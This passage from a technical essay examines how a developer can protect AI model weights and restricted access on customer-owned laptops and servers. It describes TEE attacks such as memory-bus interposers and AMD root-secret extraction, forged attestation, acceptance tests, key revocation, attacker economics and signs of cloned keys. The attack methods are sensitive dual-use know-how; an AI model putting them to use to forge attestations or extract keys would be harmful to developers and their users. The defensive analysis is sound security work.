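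Server memory also lacks protection against replay. If a memory module returns an old ciphertext from the same address, the processor decrypts it correctly and cannot detect that it is out of date. A developer might enforce a daily limit by storing a count of the model's answers only in protected memory. The owner then couldn't reset the count by restoring an old disk, but could still roll it back, for example from 19,999 to 12, with an attack like Battering RAM.

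The tagged messages between the laptop and the server avoid both problems with a MAC and a counter. Memory encryption could work the same way, and *TEE Anchor* reports that Intel's older consumer version of SGX changed the encryption with every write. But Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel gave up this stronger design to raise the encrypted memory it could support from 512 megabytes to one terabyte. If every 64-byte block had its own 8-byte counter, the counters for a terabyte would take up 128 gigabytes, and the processor would have to check them constantly and protect them from replay.

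Better encryption of the data would still leave the addresses visible, which was all that Lee and colleagues needed.

### Why an attestation key is worth more than a message

If an owner extracts the password for a company mail account from a protected component, the developer can change the password. Extracting an attestation key does more damage, because the developer's server relies on that key to decide whether a machine is protected.

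The holder of such a key can sign a report that contains the server's latest nonce, the expected measurement and a public key of the attacker's choice. Every signature is valid and the certificates lead back to Intel, but the attacker has filled in the measurement by hand and no TEE needs to be running. The Ritual engineer reports that the TEE.fail team forged a report with nonsensical measurements and that it still verified at Intel's highest trust level. The Hacker News (2025) quotes the WireTap researchers as saying their key allows "any hacker to masquerade as genuine SGX hardware".

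The key-release authority for the hospital's model would accept the forged report and send the key for the weights to an ordinary computer, even if the attacked machine never ran the model.

An attacker can also use one key to forge reports for many machines, as people do with leaked factory keys on modified phones. Equipment that costs $1,000 comes to $10 per machine if the key is used for 100 false machines. The key extracted in TEE.fail is especially useful because it certifies other attestation keys, so the attackers could create their own. However, *TEE Anchor* notes that a forged report still identifies the chip the key came from, so the server can revoke that identity.

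The forged reports also undermined attestation for NVIDIA's GPUs. Chuang and colleagues presented a genuine GPU attestation from a different computer as if it came from their own. The processor's TEE is supposed to guarantee that the GPU belongs to the same machine, but they could forge the processor's report. They passed NVIDIA's attestation this way while running a chat interface for a language model with no TEE protection. They do not claim to have extracted the GPU's own keys. A developer who releases weights to a customer's GPU server relies on the same link between processor and GPU.

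In another test, the researchers extracted one Secret Network node's private key directly from its enclave. They could use it to obtain the network's master key, which all the nodes share. A model whose copies all used one encryption key would have the same weakness.

### Extracting AMD's root secret with software alone

AMD uses a separate security processor inside the chip to sign its attestation reports. Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from an ordinary program in an AMD virtual machine, but did not extract the chip's own attestation key. Shen and Qin went further in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (May 2026), on one generation of chips and without an interposer.

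AMD's design is supposed to limit the harm from old, flawed firmware. Each chip has a secret root value, and the attestation key for a firmware version comes from hashing that value a certain number of times. In simplified form, the chain runs

*S*₂₅₅ → *S*₂₅₄ → … → *S*₀,

where *S*₂₅₅ is the root value and each arrow is one hash. Version 12 of the firmware receives *S*₁₂ and can hash it twice to get *S*₁₀, the value for version 10. Version 10 cannot go the other way. An attacker who breaks into version 10 should therefore be unable to impersonate version 12.

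Shen and Qin extracted the root value, which produces the key for every firmware version. They could then sign reports that claimed any version, so a server that rejects outdated firmware would still accept those reports. A firmware update does not help a chip whose root value has already leaked.

The attack requires full control of the server's software and the ability to replace its firmware, but it does not require opening the case. The owner has both, and a cloud administrator might too. The researchers demonstrated the attack on Milan, the first generation of AMD server chips with SEV-SNP, and do not claim that it works on later ones. AMD acknowledged the first of the two flaws and published a notice in May. The researchers have also released working code, so repeating the attack should take less skill than discovering it. A developer should not place a valuable model on a customer's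 AMD server if it uses a Milan chip.

### What Intel and AMD promise

Intel and AMD replied that they never promised to stop such attacks. Intel says that its server memory encryption does not protect against interposers, as it stated in 2021, and that it does not plan to assign WireTap or Battering RAM a public vulnerability number. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists three newer generations of Xeon processors as affected but does not change Intel's position. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that the company plans no mitigations because SEV-SNP does not cover physical attacks.

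Schneier objects that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". Many customers evidently assumed the same. Chuang and colleagues point out that blockchain projects use TEEs to avoid trusting the machine's operator, although the manufacturers rely on that operator to keep it physically secure. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* also describes these products as protection against malicious insiders.

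The manufacturers' documents support their position that physical attacks are out of scope, and that exclusion makes sense in a data center where someone else guards the hardware. But Intel also tells anyone who relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE) to understand the physical protection around it, and when the hardware is in a hospital's basement, the hospital controls that protection.

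Intel offers an optional integrity mode that adds protection against attacks like Battering RAM, which redirect memory addresses. The mode is available on fifth-generation Xeon processors and some Xeon 6 models. Battering RAM's Intel targets were third-generation machines, which owners would have to replace to get the mode. Intel does not recommend it against WireTap or TEE.fail, which read memory traffic without changing it.

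A full repair would require new hardware. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has indicated it cannot change the memory encryption of existing processors through an update. *TEE Anchor*, from September 2026, describes waiting for a robust hardware fix as unrealistic. A developer should therefore assume that an owner with modest skill and a few hundred dollars can attack the Intel and AMD server TEEs now on sale.

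### Secure elements, phones and laptops

These results come from attacks on servers and do not measure the security of phones. Server memory sits in slots so that technicians can replace it. Phone makers solder the memory in place, often directly on top of the processor, so an attacker would need different equipment and skills. Phones may still be vulnerable, because a phone's TEE may keep data in memory outside the processor, and Google rates phone TEEs as only moderately resistant to direct attacks on the hardware.

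A secure element has a smaller attack surface. Intel's attestation keys pass through main memory, where an interposer can observe their ciphertexts, but a secure element keeps its key, working memory and processor on one chip. An attacker has to measure the chip's power use or radio emissions, disturb it while it calculates, or cut it open. A secure element also performs only a few fixed operations, so it has much less software to attack.

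Secure elements and server TEEs also differ in how they are tested. Many secure elements go through Common Criteria, an international certification scheme, and at its stricter levels an independent laboratory tries to extract the keys physically. Manufacturers of server TEEs state that such attacks are out of scope. A secure element's certificate is therefore useful evidence that it can resist a hostile owner, provided the certificate covers the exact chip and software in the device.

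An owner can sometimes extract keys even from a certified security chip. In 2024, Thomas Roche of the security company NinjaLab published EUCLEAK, an attack that extracted a signing key from a YubiKey 5 by measuring emissions from its certified Infineon chip. The attack required opening the device and using roughly €10,000 of equipment. The flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 certifications. Yubico replaced the faulty code in new keys but could not update the ones it had already sold.

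EUCLEAK would let dishonest owners copy their own security keys, a problem for a developer who wants one customer per key. Each copy can impersonate only the original device. It would not let an ordinary computer pass as a protected server unless the chip holds a manufacturer's attestation key that vouches for other devices.

*Hello Again* (2026) reports an interposer attack on the mainboard of a Framework Laptop 13 that lets an attacker guess the PIN for Windows Hello, the Windows sign-in system, by brute force. The attack targets counters that can only go up, which laptops with Intel and AMD processors use to detect when someone has restored old data. The researchers found that some of the memory chips that hold these counters leak a secret key. They also found a flaw in how AMD uses the counters that lets the attack work even if the memory chip has no vulnerability.

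Windows Hello protects a laptop's user from a thief, while here the developer needs protection from the laptop's owner, but the thief and the owner have the same physical access. The message format for the laptop's file-deletion mediator relied on a session count that the owner could not reset. *Hello Again* is a good reason to keep that count on the developer's server instead, or at least to keep a second copy there.

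### Proving who holds the machine

The WireTap paper advises networks against "allowing arbitrary entities to join as trusted nodes" and recommends requiring further permission for newcomers. The Ritual engineer, who quotes this advice, found that every blockchain network that published a response to the attacks either had such controls already or added them afterward. None said it would stay open to anyone with a valid attestation. The engineer explains that attestation shows what code a machine is running, but not who controls the machine or whether anyone has tampered with it, so a network can't use the report to tell a commercial hosting company's machine from one in an attacker's garage.

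Several systems try to add the missing information. Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements let an organization sign a statement that it owns a particular machine. A remote server can compare this statement with the machine's identity in the attestation. According to the essay, the software for this had not shipped, but *TEE Anchor* reports that Intel now distributes it. AMD has a special attestation key for registered cloud companies. The system described in *TEE Anchor* works with Intel, AMD and Arm chips and adds about five milliseconds to each check.

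These statements help when a trustworthy company holds the machine. If the hospital rented a server in a guarded data center, the data center's operator could vouch for it, and the hospital's staff would have to get past the guards to reach it. A statement signed by the hospital would only confirm that the hospital has the machine, which the developer already knows and worries about. Similarly, nobody but the customer can vouch for a laptop in the customer's home. *TEE Anchor* also excludes from its threat model attackers who can physically reach the trusted organization's machines.

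Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which AEGIS and Proof-of-Guardrail used, combine the two statements because only Amazon can issue a Nitro attestation. According to the essay, Nitro does not encrypt memory or protect against an Amazon insider with physical access. For this developer, Nitro may still be a better choice than a stronger TEE in the customer's building, since the customer has no physical access to Amazon's hardware.

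### A more optimistic view

Gloria Z defends TEEs for a harder case, an international treaty under which governments check how other countries use AI. The essay, written for a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) fellowship but not an official view of the institute, takes physical attacks into account. The inspected country has the chips in its own buildings, as the hospital does, and Gloria Z considers extracting keys through an interposer one of the country's easier attacks.

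The essay nevertheless calls the security problems "numerous and fixable". Complex systems always have flaws, but years of attacks and repairs can make them safer. Gloria Z also expects commercial demand to fund much of the work, because companies already sell private AI services that run in TEEs. Giving up on TEEs might lead to direct surveillance of what people ask their models.

Gloria Z sees the inability to audit hardware as the largest gap. Outsiders can review and rebuild open software, but they cannot check how Intel, AMD or NVIDIA design and manufacture a chip or who has access to its keys. Anyone with a manufacturer's signing key could produce valid attestations without owning a chip. Governments would be unlikely to accept that risk if the manufacturer were based in a rival country. Gloria Z wants open chip designs and points to projects such as OpenTitan, parts of which are already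 in commercial products.

The argument is persuasive about future hardware, but it gives the developer little to rely on now. Open designs would let more people find mistakes, but an open chip with deterministic memory encryption would have the same weakness as a closed one. Commercial demand may not fix that weakness either, because most buyers of TEEs keep them in guarded data centers. Gloria Z concedes that a company gains little from making its product resist extreme adversaries.

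The developer's priorities also differ from a government's. An AI company that already buys Intel and NVIDIA chips for its own servers can probably live with trusting their manufacturers, but it has much more reason to worry about a customer with an interposer. WireTap's practical advice suits that threat better. Until server hardware changes, a valid attestation from a machine in the customer's possession should not be enough for the developer to release anything it cannot risk losing.

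## Testing the system, revoking keys and limiting damage

Some customers will eventually extract a key or find a place where the developer forgot a check, even if the most valuable assets stay on the developer's server. Testing can find missing checks before release. The damage from a leaked key depends on how much its holder can do with it and how soon the developer notices the leak.

### An acceptance test

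A system fails closed if it refuses to continue whenever a check fails or does not finish. The laptop app's server and protected component should fail closed in all of these tests, in which the tester plays a dishonest owner with full control of the laptop:

1. Change one byte of a tagged approval on its way to the server. The server should reject the tag, close the session and leave the action undone.
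2. Send yesterday's approval again, and then send one of today's approvals twice. The server should reject yesterday's approval because of its session number and the duplicate because of its counter.
3. Cut the connection halfway through a reply from the component. The server should discard the partial reply and treat the action as not approved.
4. Send an attestation from an edited component, and then one whose measurement is all zeros. The server should reject both and send no secrets.
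5. Start the genuine component in debug mode, which lets the owner look inside it. The server should refuse it, even though the code is the approved version.
6. Send a genuine attestation that contains an old nonce. The server should refuse it and ask for a new one.
7. Revoke a test laptop's key, and then use the key to sign a request correctly. The server should refuse the request and close any session the laptop still has open.
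8. Delete the classifier's verdict, and then replace it with an empty one. The server should withhold the model's answer both times.
9. Give the component a false address for the company's mail server. The component should refuse to connect and should not release the mail password.

A server that refused every request would pass a test that only checks whether attacks are blocked, so each test should start with a normal request that succeeds. The tester should then repeat the attack with the relevant check switched off, to confirm that the attack works without it. When Xie and colleagues searched AEGIS's network traffic for readable text, they made the test fail if no traffic had been recorded, because an empty recording would also contain no readable text.

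A separate test should check that the server rejects measurements that are all zeros. According to AWS's *Cryptographic attestation*, a guide to Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, an enclave in debug mode produces attestations with such measurements. If the developer mistakenly copied the expected measurement from a debug run, the server would accept any program running in debug mode.

AWS specifies that a Nitro attestation also includes its creation time. A time limit alone would still let the owner replay a recent attestation, so the server also needs the nonce. On Android, Google's *Make a classic API request* distinguishes standard requests, which involve some caching, from classic requests, which recompute every verdict. A classic request is the safer choice before the server grants access to the restricted tier.

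A missing verdict can be a sign of tampering. Google leaves its device verdict empty if a phone shows signs of attack or the app is not running on a physical device. Apple's *Secure your apps with App Attest* (2026) recommends treating it as a sign of fraud if a device unexpectedly reports that it does not support App Attest. App Attest now covers macOS 27, so the laptop app could use it on newer Macs. An outage can also cause a missing verdict, so the server should refuse the request without immediately closing the account.

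### What an outside review found at Google

A developer's own tests cover only the failures the developer has thought of. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang et al., 2025) describes what NCC Group found when Google hired it to examine the service that runs larger AI models for phones. Ten consultants spent 100 person-days on the work, including 15 on the public report.

The service mainly protects phone users from Google's own insiders, which is the reverse of the developer's problem. But Google must also decide which phones may use the service, and the findings about that decision apply directly to the developer. The review covered the overall architecture, the code that sets up attested sessions, the server that phones connect to, the address-hiding relay and the log of approved software. It excluded the AMD-based TEE platform and the phone apps, so it provides little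 evidence about how well either would resist a hostile owner.

The consultants reported eleven findings and rated three as medium risk, four as low and four as informational. Google said it was working on the findings and commented on some of them individually. The most relevant were:

| Finding | Rating | Possible harm | Google's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit on queued messages or on attestation data (two findings) | Medium | An attacker uses up the memory and stops the service | Working on both |
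| Timing can link a phone to its request | Medium | An insider identifies a user | Says that heavy use hides individual requests |
| The session protocol does not check a full record of its messages | Low | Various attacks on the protocol | Designing a fix |
| Fragile checking of Android key certificates | Low | The server may accept a key it should reject | General statement only |
| A malicious app can use up a phone's certificate quota | Low | An honest user loses access | Reviewing the problem |
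| Attackers may obtain a manufacturer's signing key | Informational | Unlimited requests, or honest phones blocked after revocation | General statement only |
| Owners may extract keys from their phones | Informational | Unlimited requests | General statement only |

The timing leak comes from how the service separates a user's identity from the request. A phone first gets a blinded token from an issuing server, as Apple's devices do, and then sends its request through the relay. If only one phone contacts the issuing server in a given minute and one request reaches the model just afterwards, an insider who can see both times can match them. Unusual habits, such as regularly uploading large documents, also make a user easier to pick out.

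Anderson and colleagues rated this leak hard to exploit, partly because the insider needs a privileged position. They still considered timing the most prominent privacy risk, because a single insider might try it and would probably not be caught. For the developer of a paid app, this leak matters less than the session findings.

The session code would have failed the acceptance test for absent verdicts. One function checked that each successful attestation belonged to the current session, but it reported success even if there were none. The consultants did not count this as a vulnerability, because other code should prevent the situation, but they advised Google to make the function report a failure in that case.

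They found a similar weakness in a tool for verifying approved software. A malicious input could make the tool display text of the attacker's choice and then exit with a success code, which an automated script would have treated as a pass. Google said it had since fixed the tool.

The low ratings for stolen device keys depend on what a key is worth. Anderson and colleagues expected that extracting a key would usually cost an attacker more than it earned, which is plausible for a service that summarizes messages on phones. An approved account for a model like Astra could be worth far more, so a developer should rate the finding again for its own product.

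The consultants worked mostly from code, documents and configuration files, but also recommended testing the running system. NCC Group's *Public Report* on Google's Confidential Space, another protected cloud service, describes a review that consisted mainly of such tests in a production environment. The laptop app needs both kinds of review, because reading the code is a good way to find a function that succeeds when it has nothing to check, and a live test shows whether the released version includes the fix.

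### Containing a compromised device

If each device has its own key, the developer can cut off one laptop without affecting the others. The developer can limit the damage further by making each laptop use its key to obtain a temporary credential that expires after perhaps an hour, so malware that copies the credential can't use it for longer than that. An attacker who has extracted the device key can keep requesting new credentials until the server revokes the key, so the developer also needs to limit requests.

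The server should count requests per device and per account, and it can set lower limits for expensive or dangerous features. It probably cannot ask the platform owner to check the device on every request, since Google allows each app 10,000 integrity requests a day by default. The developer can ask Google for a higher limit, but it is simpler to check the device occasionally and have the device sign each request in between with its enrolled key.

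When something looks wrong, the developer can restrict the device in stages:

1. Ask for a fresh attestation and lower the request limit.
2. Suspend access to the restricted tier and to tools that can do lasting harm.
3. Suspend the key, and tell the customer why and how to appeal.
4. Revoke the key permanently once there is good evidence that somebody has copied it.

Google's *Overview of the Play Integrity API* recommends a similar tiered system, and Apple advises developers to assess the risk before blocking anyone. For the restricted tier, the developer should suspend access at the first serious warning sign and investigate afterwards. A few hours without access would annoy an approved security tester, but a criminal could do a great deal of harm in that time.

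Google's list of bad attestation keys also distinguishes suspended keys from revoked ones. Google learns of leaks by analyzing attestations in use, finding keys on public websites and hearing from researchers. How quickly it acts depends partly on how many phones would lose access. A developer that relies only on Google's list must wait for Google to learn of a leak and act on it, so it should also keep its own list, which it can update within minutes.

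Old copies of a revocation list cause further delay. Chan's *Store certificate revocation status locally* describes a change that lets an offline Android device skip the revocation check in some cases, for example when all the certificates are less than 32 days old. That may be reasonable for a phone without a connection, but the developer's server is always online, so it should download Google's list as often as Google specifies and refuse new enrolments if its copy gets too old.

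Honest users need a way to regain access after their device fails a check or their credential is stolen. Google's *Remediation dialogs* describes messages that an app can show to help a user fix a failed check. The app then requests a new verdict. If malware has stolen a credential, the customer can remove the malware from the laptop and enrol a new key, again using more than a password to prove their identity.

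Recovery is harder when the fault is in the hardware, as with a leaked root secret or a shared factory key. XDA Developers' *Google’s Remote Key Provisioning will be mandated in Android 13* notes that owners of phones with a revoked factory key could lose access to some protected content. The developer could send affected customers a hardware security key and keep them on the ordinary tier until it arrives.

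### The cost of each stolen request

Faster revocation makes a stolen key less profitable. If a key costs *C* to extract, allows *q* requests a day and works for *d* days, each request costs the attacker *C*/(*q* × *d*). Suppose, for illustration, that a key costs $1,000 to extract and the server allows 500 requests a day. Revocation after 60 days gives the attacker 30,000 requests at about 3 cents each, while revocation after 7 days gives 3,500 at about 29 cents. A reseller who could charge 10 cents per request would make a profit if revocation took 60 days but lose money if it took 7.

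An attacker who already owns the equipment pays less for the next key. Suppose $900 of the $1,000 pays for reusable equipment and $100 for the laptop and the work. With *n* keys, each one costs $900/*n* + $100:

| Keys extracted | Cost per key | Cost per request, revoked after 60 days | Cost per request, revoked after 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000 | 3.3 cents | 29 cents |
| 10 | $190 | 0.6 cents | 5.4 cents |
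| 100 | $109 | 0.4 cents | 3.1 cents |

An attacker with 100 keys therefore pays about as much per request under the fast response as an attacker with one key pays under the slow response. Lowering the limit to 100 requests a day would multiply every price by five but would also stop some honest customers from working. Subscriptions add to the attacker's costs, which is one reason to look for groups of accounts that share a payment method.

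The calculation assumes that one key gives access to one device's allowance. If an attacker extracted a manufacturer's key for $1,000 and used it to enrol 100 false devices, and the developer took 7 days to revoke them, each request would cost the attacker about 0.3 cents.

The calculation also fails when a single request can do serious harm. Someone using a model to break into a hospital's network needs only one good answer, which might arrive on the first day, after they have paid $1,000. Revoking the key on day 7 or day 60 then makes no difference. For such requests, the developer has to rely on checks that run before the answer leaves the server, such as classifiers and human review of unusual requests.

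### Signs of a shared or cloned key

A counter is one of the best ways to detect a cloned key. App Attest, for example, includes one in each signed assertion, and Apple advises developers to check it on the server. If an attacker copies a key when its counter is at 800 and the owner goes on to 812, the attacker's next request has the number 801, which the server has already seen. Two requests sent almost together can arrive in the wrong order, so the server should allow for small differences over a few seconds.

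The counter detects nothing if only one copy is in use, for instance because the attacker bought the laptop and stopped using it. It also doesn't detect a genuine phone that responds on behalf of other machines, a problem developers discuss on Apple's forum in *How can a compromised device pass attestations*.

For that case, Apple's *Assessing fraud risk* describes a count of approximately how many keys a device has attested for the app in the last 30 days, which should normally be low. The Android Developers Blog (2025) describes Google's *recent device activity* signal, which shows whether a phone has requested an unusually large number of integrity checks. Google's *device recall* feature, in beta at the time, lets developers recognize a phone they have flagged before, even after it has been reset.

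All of these signs can have innocent explanations:

| Sign in the logs | Possible abuse | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A counter repeats or goes backward | Two machines use the same key | Messages arrived out of order |
| One key connects from distant places at once | A cloned key | A VPN or a company proxy |
| One device attests many keys | It serves other people's apps | The owner reinstalled the app or restored a backup |
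| Very frequent integrity checks | Automated traffic | A fault makes the app retry |
| Requests arrive day and night | Somebody resells the account | The customer runs scheduled jobs |
| A flagged phone returns with a new account | A banned user comes back | Somebody bought the phone second-hand |

False alarms can outnumber real ones. Suppose 100 of 100,000 laptops have cloned keys, and a test catches 90% of them but also flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 90 laptops with cloned keys and 999 belonging to honest customers, so only about 8% of the alarms would be correct. The developer should look for a second sign before revoking a key. A repeated counter value from a distant location is much stronger evidence than a repeated value or a distant location alone.

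### How much user data detection needs

Counters and request totals are the signs of abuse that intrude least on privacy, because they reveal little about what a customer is doing. Locations show where people live and travel, and prompts may contain medical or business secrets, but such data often provides the strongest evidence of organized abuse. Anthropic's case against the distillation accounts, for example, relied on IP addresses, payment methods and similar prompts.

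For privacy reasons, Apple's attested keys do not survive a reinstall or a transfer to another user, so an honest user's phone can attest several keys in a month. Google's device recall keeps a record through a reset, which makes a banned user easier to recognize but may also count against the phone's next owner. Google provides basic app and device checks by default, and developers can choose whether to add recent activity and device recall.

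Blinded tokens with a cap per phone, as in Private AI Compute, limit the damage one phone can do without recording who asked what. However, the operator cannot trace a harmful request to a phone and revoke that phone's key.

The laptop app's developer could keep counters, request totals and approximate locations for every account, and delete the locations after 30 days. It could compare prompts across accounts only when those records suggest abuse, though it would miss some careful resellers. Closer monitoring is easier to justify for the restricted tier, because each customer applies for access and can agree to the monitoring in advance.
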